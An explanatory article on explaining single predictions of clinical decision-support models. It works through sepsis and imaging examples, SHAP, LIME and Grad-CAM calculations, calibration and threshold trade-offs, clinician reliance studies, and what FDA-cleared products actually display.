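# Explanations of single predictions in clinical decision support, and what clinicians need beyond them

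## What an explanation can tell a clinician

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a patient. The earliest systems, from the late 1950s, applied fixed rules. Modern ones use machine learning, according to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025). A program learns from earlier patients' records how to turn measurements into a prediction. The result may be a mark on an X-ray, a list of possible diagnoses or a percentage.

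Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a common target for prediction models because early treatment saves lives and the early signs are easy to miss. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a widely used model that uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication.

A hypothetical 68-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. His heart rate is 115, he has a slight fever, and his blood lactate, which often rises when tissues run short of oxygen, is above normal. The hospital's model estimates his risk of sepsis at 40%, compared with an average of 10% across all the patients it scores. The doctor on duty could take blood cultures and start antibiotics, or she could decide that the operation explains his fever and fast pulse, and wait.

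### Four questions about one number

The doctor may want to know why the model gives this number for this patient, how the model works in general, how often it is right for patients like this one, and what to do next. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) reports similar questions from interviews with nine doctors and research nurses about a planned system for predicting events such as unplanned hospital admissions. All nine asked why a patient's risk was high. Six asked what they could do to lower it, five asked about the data behind the model, and four asked about its performance. Those four wanted to know on which patients the model might do worse, and none mentioned a standard performance measure. One participant with long experience of AI systems also asked which algorithm made the predictions and why the developers had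 chosen it, so that she could tell when to rely on her own experience instead.

A sample of nine people, four of them recruited inside the company building the system, cannot show how common each question is. The design team answered "why" with a ranked list of the patient's risk factors. For "what can I do", it used a method that looks for changes to the record that would lower the predicted risk. The first version proposed impossible changes, such as removing a past emergency visit, so the engineers excluded such factors and linked others to actions, such as a pneumonia vaccination. They doubted that general statements about the model's weak spots would hold up, so they displayed an uncertainty range beside each prediction instead. This did not answer the clinicians' question about performance, because a range around one patient's risk does not show a doctor that the model does badly on,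 say, people with kidney failure.

Radiologists also seem to want to know both why software flagged something and what it can and cannot do. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts about software that reads chest X-rays. The participants thought clinicians should know both, but did not expect them to follow the whole algorithm.

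### Explaining one prediction and describing the model

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one prediction for one patient or image. It comes in several forms, here with invented details for the man on the surgical ward:

- A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the prediction. The lactate might add 15 percentage points, the heart rate 10 and the recent operation 8, while a normal blood pressure takes off 3; together they make up the 30 points between the average of 10% and his 40%.
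- A heat map colours the regions of an image that an explanation method scores as important, such as a patch at the base of one lung on his chest X-ray.
- A rule states conditions that his record meets and that lead the model to predict a high risk, for instance a raised lactate together with a heart rate above 110.
- A case-based system shows earlier patients whose records resemble his, and what happened to them.
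- A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction: with a normal lactate, the model would have put his risk at 20%.
- Written reasoning is the step-by-step text that a language model gives with its answer, and *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists systems that combine it with passages from clinical guidelines.

All of these concern the model's output, not the disease. The counterfactual does not mean that lowering lactate would protect the patient, since lactate may be a sign of the infection rather than its cause. A local explanation can therefore point the doctor to something worth checking, but the doctor needs other evidence to choose a treatment.

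Where the explanation comes from also matters. An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a score that adds two points for a raised lactate and one for a fast pulse. The calculation is itself the explanation. A large neural network can't be read this way, so developers who want to explain it usually turn to a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model is trained. SHAP, for example, uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among its inputs. A separate method can misrepresent what the model computed. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches that computation.

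Model-level information describes the model as a whole: its purpose, training data, accuracy by patient group, known failures and limits of use. Regulators distinguish it from explanation. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote with its Canadian and British counterparts, uses the word "logic" for information about how a device reached an output. It lists logic among other items, including intended use, performance, known failure modes and patient groups underrepresented in the data. The regulators recommend providing the logic when it is available and easy to understand.

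A global explanation describes how the model works in general. It might list the inputs that count most across all patients, but it contains no information about the model's accuracy.

*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021) compared local and global explanations in an experiment where 80 students played patients of a simulated diagnostic program. The program first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome and some weeks later corrected this to coeliac disease. One group received a reason for each decision (local), another received a tutorial at the start on how the program worked and why it could err (global), and a third received neither. Only the reasons for each decision raised satisfaction around the time the diagnosis changed, but at the end both groups that received explanations reported a better grasp of the program's method than the third.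 The participants were students rather than clinicians, but the result suggests that satisfaction with an explanation should not be taken as a measure of understanding.

### How often the model is right

Suppose the hospital follows 100 patients, of whom 10 develop sepsis, and the software raises an alert whenever the predicted risk passes a certain level.

| | Developed sepsis | Did not develop sepsis | Total |
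|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| No alert | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the software raises an alert, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it raises no alert, here 72 of 90, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 6 of 24, or 25%. A doctor who has just received an alert needs the positive predictive value, while a manager who wants to know how many cases the software misses needs the sensitivity.

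The hospital can trade missed cases against false alerts by moving the decision threshold, the level of risk at which the alert goes off. A lower threshold might catch 8 of the 10 cases but produce 40 alerts, 32 of them false. No statistical formula settles which threshold is better. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should depend on the harm of each kind of mistake. In their example, a model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who choose the more extensive operation at a risk of 10% or above accept up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour.

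These figures also depend on where the model runs. If the invented sepsis model had the same sensitivity and specificity at a hospital where 10 patients in 500 develop sepsis, it would catch 6 of the 10 but raise 98 false alerts among the other 490. Its positive predictive value would drop from 25% to about 6%. For this reason, researchers carry out external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or periods not used to build it.

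In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which, according to its maker, 731 US hospitals were using in August 2025. A doctor could not learn their findings from an explanation of one patient's score. The study covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, specificity ranged from 83% to 96% and positive predictive value from 13% to 26%. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, that threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a score of 25 would have raised an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The model also depends on a blood count in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the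 sepsis criteria within that hour with no blood count available, so they had no reliable prediction beforehand.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value describe alerts. Checking the 40% itself means measuring the model's calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match how often the event happens. If the model is well calibrated, about 40 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40% develop sepsis. If only 20 do, the model predicts twice the actual risk for such patients. The feature attribution for the man on the ward would be the same in either case, because it divides the 40% among the input features without testing whether the 40% is accurate.

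Poor calibration can change treatment for many patients. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a comparison of two models of heart disease risk in two million British patients. The models ranked patients by risk almost equally well, but one overestimated the risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the model that overestimated risk would have selected 206. A model can lose its calibration just by being moved from a university hospital, which sees more patients with the disease, to a regional one.

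Only data on groups can show how often the model is right "for patients like this one", and the groups cannot be very narrow. Van Calster and McLernon's team regard correct risks for every combination of patient characteristics as a utopian goal. They also cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. If one patient in ten develops sepsis, reaching 200 cases takes about 2,000 patients, and a hospital may never see that many men in their sixties who have just had bowel surgery.

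### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, whether the doctor acts on the prediction. The two often go together, but Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust for relying on a system. A doctor with thirty patients on a night shift may order antibiotics after every alert because that is quicker than examining everyone.

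Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) divides the mistakes caused by relying too much on automation into errors of commission, such as treating a patient because of a false alert, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a sick patient because no alert sounded. It adds that people are more prone to rely too much on automation when they have little time to think, as is usual with sepsis. A single risk estimate is hard to call right or wrong, since a prediction of 40% is not wrong just because the patient stays well, so reliance is easier to study in tasks with a definite answer.

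Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 1,384 instances the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and the dermatologists switched to the right answer in only 139 of them, or 10%. In 569 instances the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and they kept their answer in 487, or about 86%. They therefore corrected 139 answers and gave up 82 right ones, a net gain of 57 in over 5,000, which fits the average gain in accuracy of 1%. Under-reliance left 1,245 answers wrong, far more than the 82 lost to over-reliance. An explanation that only made the dermatologists more cautious about the advice would have worsened their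 under-reliance, and one that only made them more trusting would also have led them to accept more bad advice.

Researchers disagree about what would help the doctor on the surgical ward. Some would explain each prediction, so that she can compare the factors behind it with what she knows about the patient. Others would build the system from rules or similar cases from the start, so that nobody has to work out afterwards how it reached a prediction. More sceptical researchers think she needs proof from careful testing that the model works, and doesn't need explanations of single predictions. A fourth group would tell her which patients the model works for, where it fails and how often.

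## What deployed systems show clinicians

Researchers often treat local explanations as the usual kind. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) tested three post hoc forms of local explanation and described them as covering common approaches in clinical settings. That may be true of products that provide explanations, but it doesn't establish how many products do. The best evidence on this comes from software that analyzes medical images, because the FDA publishes a summary of each product it clears for sale in the United States.

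### A count of 104 image-reading products

McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, reviewed these summaries by hand and found 140 clearances between January 2016 and October 2023. These covered 104 products, because some makers had cleared several versions of the same software. For each product, they recorded the main prediction (the software's estimate of whether a disease is present) and anything the software displays to support it. They sorted the products into five types.

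| Type | When the clinician meets it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Before reading the image | A flag on suspicious cases |
| Detection | While reading | Marks on suspicious regions |
| Diagnosis | While reading | A score or category, without marking lesions across the exam |
| Detection and diagnosis | While reading | Marks together with a score or category |
| Autonomous | No clinician reads the image | A result for the whole exam |

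Triage tools made up 59% of the products and detection tools 19%. The mix depended heavily on the disease. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage tools, while the 14 for breast cancer included every type except autonomous tools. Most products gave a yes or no as their main prediction. Among the rest, numerical scores were about three times as common as categories such as low, medium and high suspicion.

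The products most often offered no explanation. Triage tools, about 61 of the 104 products, account for much of this because they give only a flag. Products that offered more usually showed a location, for example with a box or a heat map. Five described the finding in words, five gave measurements and one displayed similar images from its training data. None offered a counterfactual explanation, which for an image would be a slightly altered version that reverses the prediction. Academic work has a different emphasis. Of 51 studies that tried out explanations on clinicians in imaging, 37 tested attributions.

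McNamara and colleagues included only products that use deep learning, the technique behind most recent image software, and that fall in regulatory categories for finding or diagnosing disease. This limits how far the count supports the wider claim. They also classified explanations by what appears on the screen, so a box that the model itself draws and a post hoc heat map both count as locations.

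### Why triage tools do not mark findings

A triage tool might analyse each scan as it arrives and notify the radiologist if it detects signs of a bleed in the brain, so that she can read that scan first. When she opens the scan, it has no mark on it. The definition in the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) excludes software that marks or highlights a location in the original image or directs anyone's attention to one. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry is stricter and rules out any information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification.

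The FDA's 2020 order gives no reason for the ban, but the reason may be one of the risks it lists, that clinicians might use the notification to interpret the scan or support a diagnosis. A flag changes the order in which a radiologist reads her scans, whereas a box around a supposed bleed could change what she concludes from one. The usual evidence for a triage tool does not cover effects on her conclusions because, according to McNamara and colleagues, the core study for clearance tests the software on its own. They also cite a letter in which the FDA reminded hospitals that triage tools for blocked large arteries in the brain, a cause of stroke, are not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage.

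Makers can still include an image with a notification. BriefCase-Triage, which looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans taken for other reasons, sends a compressed preview. Its FDA indications for use describe the preview as informational and not for diagnosis.

Because US rules forbid triage tools from giving the most common form of local explanation, a radiologist who sees no bleed on a flagged scan does not know whether the software reacted to a flaw in the image or to a faint bleed that she has missed. The order does require some model-level information, since the maker's labelling must describe situations in which the software may fail.

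### Whether a box is an explanation

Detection tools only mark locations on an image. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) covers software for breast lesions, lung nodules and tooth decay, and describes the software's purpose as directing the clinician's attention to portions of an image. A box around a lung nodule shows where the software found something suspicious, but not whether the nodule's size, density or ragged edge made it look suspicious.

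A mark on the image serves a different purpose when the main output is a rating of the whole exam. If software rates a mammogram 8 out of 10 for suspicion, a highlighted region shows the radiologist which area the software flagged as suspicious, and she can compare it with her own impression.

McNamara and colleagues count both as explanations, because a location can help the clinician understand and trust the prediction. They acknowledge that a location conveys only "where", while descriptions, measurements and similar cases convey something of "what" or "why". If locations were excluded, at most 11 products, about one in ten, would have an explanation. Even some of those would be doubtful. A measured width of 2 cm describes the lesion and may be useful to the radiologist, but it does not show that the width led to the prediction.

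The stricter definition seems better for judging whether a product gives reasons. It would be a poor measure of usefulness, though, because a box lets a radiologist check a finding in seconds and dismiss it if she sees only a blood vessel. Either way, everything McNamara and colleagues counted as an explanation concerns one image or one lesion, not how the model performs across patients.

### Newer counts

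The market has grown a great deal since October 2023. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026 and found 1,614 authorisations, nearly half of them (751) from 2024 or later. The study did not record explanations, but it shows that the 2024 count covered only a small part of the market. The two most common regulatory categories, both for software that processes radiological images, account for 466 authorisations, and McNamara and colleagues excluded both. Another 399 are for imaging systems such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, in which AI typically does jobs such as reducing noise or positioning the patient. Many of these systems produce no separate diagnosis to explain.

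The main triage category has 86 authorisations, about 5% of the list. The earlier figure of 59% is consistent with this because it was a share of products that find or diagnose disease. The units also differ because Alshahrani counted every new version, so the 35 entries from one maker, Aidoc, correspond to six product names.

In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 for words such as "explainable", "interpretability" and "transparency", and judged by hand whether each mention amounted to evidence. After excluding 586 summaries without relevant content, they found explanation methods in 18 of the remaining 519 (3.5%), or 1.6% of all 1,105. Most of the 18 described generic visualisations, heat maps or highlighted regions, and only five summaries used the word "explainability". The yearly share never rose above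 5.5%, and in 2023 it was zero.

These figures are far lower than those of McNamara and colleagues, probably in large part because of the method. Salih and colleagues included devices of every kind, and their search terms did not include "box", "mark" or "location", so they could easily have missed a summary that described a detection tool's marks in ordinary language. They also relied on what makers report to the public, and these summaries may omit features that appear on the screen. The 3.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many products provide explanations, but better evidence that makers seldom present explanation as part of the case for their product.

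Neither newer study sorts products by form of explanation, so the 2024 breakdown is still the most detailed. Repeating it would take a lot of work because the FDA's databases hold little information about each device and the PDF summaries are not searchable, as Kavishwar (2026) notes in *FDA AI Search*. Kavishwar used a language model to extract the summaries' contents. New summaries should keep coming, since Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026) reports that in April the agency refused a petition to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage software from review before sale.

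### Risk scores in the patient record

The 2024 count does not include risk scores like the one for the man on the surgical ward. Most information about how these scores are displayed comes from documents published by makers and hospitals. These documents describe individual products, so they can't be used to estimate percentages across products.

Besides its sepsis model, Epic supplies the Epic Deterioration Index, which is meant to warn staff that a hospital patient may soon become much sicker. It combines 17 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values, age and the need for extra oxygen, according to Asante, a hospital group in Oregon. At Houston Methodist in Texas, the software updates a colour-coded number every 15 minutes and shows it on the patient's summary report, on display boards and in a column of the patient list. According to Houston Methodist's tip sheet for doctors,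 *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021), an overview page in the patient's chart also highlights the score and gives the contributing factors. Doctors there can therefore get a local explanation, but the patient list shows them only the colour-coded number.

The index is a logistic regression, as Stanford Medicine's *HIMSS Davies Award Case Study* (2023) states. A model of this type multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

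log-odds of deterioration = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here each x is an input, each b is its weight, and the odds are the probability of deterioration divided by the probability of no deterioration. If the weight for each extra breath per minute were 0.04, an invented figure, then breathing 26 times a minute instead of 16 would add 0.4 to a patient's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Developers can calculate such contributions directly from the weights, so the index needs no post hoc explanation.

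In *Predictive DSI* (2025), Epic promises documentation within the system, and visual aids and notification text in the normal workflow, to help users understand the factors its predictive models use. The document covers all of these models together, so it does not specify what a doctor sees next to a sepsis score. It also describes tools that health systems can use to test a model on their own data, compare its performance between patient groups and watch for changes over time. Doctors on the ward learn the results only if their hospital passes them on.

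eCART, from the company AgileMD, estimates a ward patient's risk of death or transfer to intensive care. It calculates a score when staff record a vital sign and displays it in the patient record. In its registry entry for the *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, AgileMD writes that clinicians review the score, its trend and "contextual information", a phrase that might mean a list of contributing variables or simply recent measurements. A trend is useful in its own right, since a score that has doubled overnight calls for a different response from one that has been high all week, but it does not explain either score. The entry also gives overall accuracy figures and warns that the FDA has not cleared eCART for children, intensive care or outpatients. Neither AgileMD's entry nor Epic's document mentions showing, beside a patient's score, how often the model is right for similar patients.

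### Tools built on language models

A language model can answer a clinician's question in prose, and developers can add citations or written reasoning to the answer. US law gives them a motive to include such support. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) lists four conditions that decision support software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device, including that it must not analyse medical images or certain other signals and that it must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that recommends an antibiotic and links to the relevant guideline gives the doctor something to review. Exempt software can reach hospitals without an FDA summary, so it does not appear in counts based on those summaries.

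With a citation, the doctor can open the guideline and check whether it supports the recommendation, even if she doesn't know how the model arrived at it. With written reasoning, she can look for a wrong step, such as a missed penicillin allergy. *Clinical AI in Radiology* discusses written reasoning alongside two more technical options for language models that work on radiology text. Attention maps show how much weight a model gives each piece of text, but the most heavily weighted pieces are not always the ones that influenced the answer. TokenSHAP, an adaptation of SHAP, scores each piece of text for importance. Developers could use these methods, but their appearance in a review is not evidence that commercial products display them.

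Each of these additions, such as a box on a scan or a list of factors with a score, applies to a single case. Many deployed products explain nothing, and those that do explain their output do so case by case, so the claim that deployed clinical AI mostly offers local explanations needs correcting.

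## The case for explaining each prediction with SHAP values and heat maps

A hospital can judge a sepsis model by its results over thousands of patients, but a doctor on the surgical ward has to decide about one patient. If she withholds antibiotics and the patient gets worse, she is responsible, and the model's average accuracy will not show that her decision was reasonable. Supporters of local explanations therefore argue that a doctor can make good use of a prediction only if she knows what produced it and can compare those reasons with her own knowledge of the patient.

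### Comparing the model's reasons with the patient

Suppose the man had several doses of salbutamol for asthma an hour before his blood test. The drug can raise both lactate and heart rate without any infection, and the model has no input for it. The doctor cannot tell from the 40% alone whether the drug has inflated the figure. If a feature attribution lists lactate and heart rate as the main contributors, she has reason to think his risk is lower. If instead his abdomen has become rigid, which may mean the bowel is leaking where the surgeon joined it, and nothing in the attribution reflects this, she has grounds to put his risk above 40%.

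*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) defends explanations by comparing decision support with laboratory tests. Doctors know in general which chemical reactions produce a blood result, but nobody can explain an individual result to them. AI systems can usually supply both general (global) and individual (local) explanations. Amann and colleagues think global explanations may be enough for some uses, but that riskier uses need local explanations to protect patients.

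Supporters of explaining each prediction accept that a system needs thorough clinical testing, but point out that even a well-tested system makes mistakes. Some are systematic, for instance when a patient differs from the people in the training data. Others are random and come from noise or recording errors. When a doctor disagrees with the system, an explanation should help the doctor work out which of them is wrong, mostly when the error is systematic. Random errors are much harder to spot, and if the doctor agrees with the system's mistake, probably nobody will notice it.

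A doctor who knows which factors raised a patient's risk can also discuss them with the patient, who can then take a real part in the decision. Amann and colleagues conclude that leaving out explanations threatens core values of medical ethics, and that good performance alone is enough only where no explanation is possible.

Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, set out arguments for and against explanation in intensive care. In its favor, they ask how doctors can take responsibility for decisions based on models they don't fully understand, and they compare an explained prediction to a second opinion from a colleague. They also describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of variables that nobody had selected beforehand. One strong predictor was a visit from a priest. The model might have been accurate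 at that hospital, but its predictions could have gone wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed. An explanation that listed the visit would have alerted doctors to this risk.

A model with such defects can still have high accuracy. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a program to classify messages from online discussion groups as being about Christianity or atheism. It was right for 94% of messages not used in training, but explanations of single predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. This is good evidence that such explanations help developers, but weaker evidence for showing them to doctors, because a defect of this kind affects many patients and developers should find it before the model is used on a ward.

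Amann and colleagues base their defence on an analysis of concepts and earlier literature, not on an experiment. Their central assumption, that doctors can use an explanation to recognise a wrong prediction, needs testing with real users. They also argue for providing explanations because doctors will rarely have time to analyse in depth why they disagree with a system, but a doctor that short of time may not study the explanation either.

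### What health professionals ask for

Many clinicians seem to want reasons for single predictions. In *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies of what health professionals want from AI systems, 16 of which dealt with explanation. Twelve studies stressed local explanations and six stressed global ones. Clinicians most often wanted to know which features the model had used for a particular output and how much each had mattered, an interest reported in 11 studies. They also wanted to know how certain the output was and, in some situations, to see similar earlier cases. Some would look into the reasons only when a result surprised them.

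Liu and colleagues suggest three causes for the preference for explanations of single predictions. These explanations fit the way doctors think about individual patients, help doctors justify decisions for which they are professionally and legally responsible, and are easier to use under pressure than a general account of the model.

The review reasonably supports the claim that clinicians want local explanations, but not the claim that they want them more than facts about the model's performance. Seventeen of the 22 studies were qualitative, and the review counted how many studies raised a subject, not how many clinicians preferred it. The comparison also depends on the review's categories. Liu and colleagues counted the certainty of an output as part of local explanation, knowledge of when the model makes mistakes as part of global explanation, and figures such as sensitivity under a separate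 heading for the model itself. At least one of the studies also interviewed people from software and social media companies. Some of the clinicians Liao and colleagues interviewed wanted both reasons and facts about performance.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on the game theory problem of sharing a group's winnings fairly among players who contributed different amounts. In a clinical model, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

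A simplified sepsis model might use only two inputs, lactate and breathing rate, and predict 10% on average. For the man on the surgical ward, it would predict 20% from his lactate alone, 14% from his breathing rate alone and 40% from both. The attribution has to divide the 30-point rise from 10% to 40% between the two inputs.

SHAP measures how much the prediction changes as a patient's values are revealed one at a time. The change from each value depends on the order in which they are revealed, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

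| Order | Rise from lactate | Rise from breathing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Breathing rate first | 40 − 14 = 26 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 18 | 12 |

Lactate gets 18 percentage points and breathing rate 12, which add up to 30. The Shapley formula expresses the same calculation for any number of inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

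Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs that does not contain i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only those inputs. The sum runs over every possible S, including the empty set. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i joins S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains the other input, and each case has a weight of 1/2:

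φ(lactate) = ½ (20 − 10) + ½ (40 − 14) = 5 + 13 = 18

φ(breathing rate) = ½ (14 − 10) + ½ (40 − 20) = 2 + 10 = 12

Lactate alone raises the prediction by 10 points and breathing rate alone by 4. The other 16 of the 30 points appear only when both are present. SHAP splits these 16 points equally, so lactate gets 10 + 8 and breathing rate 4 + 8. A doctor who sees "18" and "12" cannot tell that more than half of the rise depends on the combination. Without the lactate result, the prediction would fall by 26 points, to 14%, rather than by the 18 points SHAP assigns to lactate.

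Lundberg and Lee recommend this division because, once one has settled how to treat unknown inputs, it is the only additive one with three properties:

- The SHAP values and the average prediction add up exactly to the patient's prediction.
- An input that is missing from the patient's record gets zero.
- If developers change the model so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its SHAP value does not fall.

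They also tested whether the division matches people's intuition. Thirty people recruited online learned of a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with either fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They then divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. SHAP gives each symptom 1 point when measured from a patient with neither. The participants' most common answer agreed much more closely with SHAP than with two rival methods. The test shows that the division seems natural, but not that it helps anyone judge an opaque model, because the participants were not clinicians and knew the full scoring rule.

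### Filling in the unknown inputs

The calculation needs a prediction for a patient whose breathing rate is unknown, but most models cannot run with an arbitrary input missing. SHAP usually fills in the missing input with values from reference patients. To predict from lactate alone, a program keeps the man's lactate, inserts each reference patient's breathing rate in turn and averages the model's outputs. If four reference patients breathe 14, 16, 18 and 24 times a minute, and the outputs are 14%, 15%, 17% and 34%, the prediction from lactate alone is their average, 20%.

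The choice of reference patients therefore affects the explanation. If the reference group were intensive care patients with an average prediction of 30%, SHAP would have only 10 percentage points to divide among the inputs, even though the model and the patient were the same. SHAP values explain why a patient's prediction differs from the average for a particular group, so a doctor needs to know which group was used.

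Borrowing values one input at a time also treats the inputs as unrelated, which can make SHAP values misleading. For example, it can pair the man's high lactate with another patient's slow breathing, a combination that may hardly ever occur.

The number of sets also grows quickly, from four with two inputs to more than a million with 20, so programs usually estimate SHAP values from a sample of the sets or use shortcuts for particular types of model. For a logistic regression such as the Epic Deterioration Index, if the inputs are unrelated, an input's SHAP value on the log-odds scale is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value.

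### How LIME differs

Ribeiro and colleagues developed an earlier method, LIME, which approximates the model for records similar to one patient's. It makes many copies of the patient's record, removes some details from each, and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple formula to the results, counting copies more heavily the more closely they resemble the original. The formula gives a weight to each of a small number of inputs, and these weights are the explanation. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

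A complex model may resemble a mountain range that no simple formula can describe, but a small patch of hillside is close to a flat slope, and LIME estimates that slope. The estimate depends on the size of the patch, which the user sets by choosing how quickly a copy's weight falls as it becomes less like the original. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model bends sharply even close to the patient, a formula this simple may not describe it faithfully.

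SHAP values must add up to the patient's prediction, but LIME's weights need not. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's calculation produces the Shapley values when it weights the altered copies of the patient's data in a particular way. A widely used version of SHAP uses this method.

### Heat maps from Grad-CAM

An X-ray has no short list of named inputs. A program could calculate a SHAP value for each pixel or patch, but a common alternative for convolutional neural networks is Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal calculations. These networks pass an image through a series of layers that detect patterns. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to larger and more complex shapes. The last of these layers outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps, each with high values where a particular pattern appears in the image.

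Grad-CAM first measures how much the score for the finding, say pneumonia, would change if the values in each feature map rose slightly. This rate of change is a gradient. The average gradient over a map becomes the map's weight:

αₖ = average over all positions of ∂y / ∂Aₖ

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Here y is the score for pneumonia, Aₖ is feature map k and αₖ is its weight. The second formula adds the weighted maps at each position and sets negative results to zero, so only regions that support the finding get a colour.

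Suppose a network has two feature maps with weights of 2 and −1. At the base of the man's left lung, the maps' values are 0.9 and 0.2, so the weighted sum is 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6 and the area is strongly coloured. At his shoulder the values are 0.1 and 0.8, which gives −0.6, so the shoulder stays uncoloured. The program then stretches the grid over the original X-ray. The grid might have only 7 × 7 cells, so the result is usually a smooth blob rather than an outline of the disease.

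*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes its method as a generalisation of an earlier technique that worked only with certain network designs. Developers can apply it to any convolutional network without changing or retraining the network, which helps explain the method's appeal.

A heat map, like a box, lets a radiologist quickly check a prediction. If the colour covers the letter R that marks the patient's right side, she has good reason to doubt the result. Abgrall and colleagues describe a study that used related image explanations on models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and found that some models relied on such markers or on the patient's position. They also warn that a heat map can show which area of an image influenced a prediction but not what the model detected there, a limit that boxes share.

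### Attention maps

The weights in an attention map come from a normal step in the network's own calculation. The network first gives each part of its input a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σ exp(eⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the score of part i. If three hospital visits have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network combines information from the visits in those proportions.

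*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to patient records. The model predicts heart failure from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded at earlier visits. It reads the most recent visit first and works backwards, to imitate a doctor going through a file. Choi and colleagues point out that the weights of the visits show which ones influenced the prediction but not why, so they added a second set of weights for the information within each visit. They could then calculate how much each diagnosis or drug contributed by combining both sets with the rest of the model's formula.

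In one patient's record, old skin problems contributed little to the predicted risk of heart failure, which was about 25%, while recent heart rhythm, valve and artery disease contributed a lot. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits, so that the heart problems came first and the skin problems last, the predicted risk dropped to 9%. When they added two drugs for the rhythm disorder to the original record, it dropped to 22%. They took this as a sign that proper medication can reduce the risk of heart failure. However, like a counterfactual explanation, the calculation concerns the model's output and not the patient's disease.

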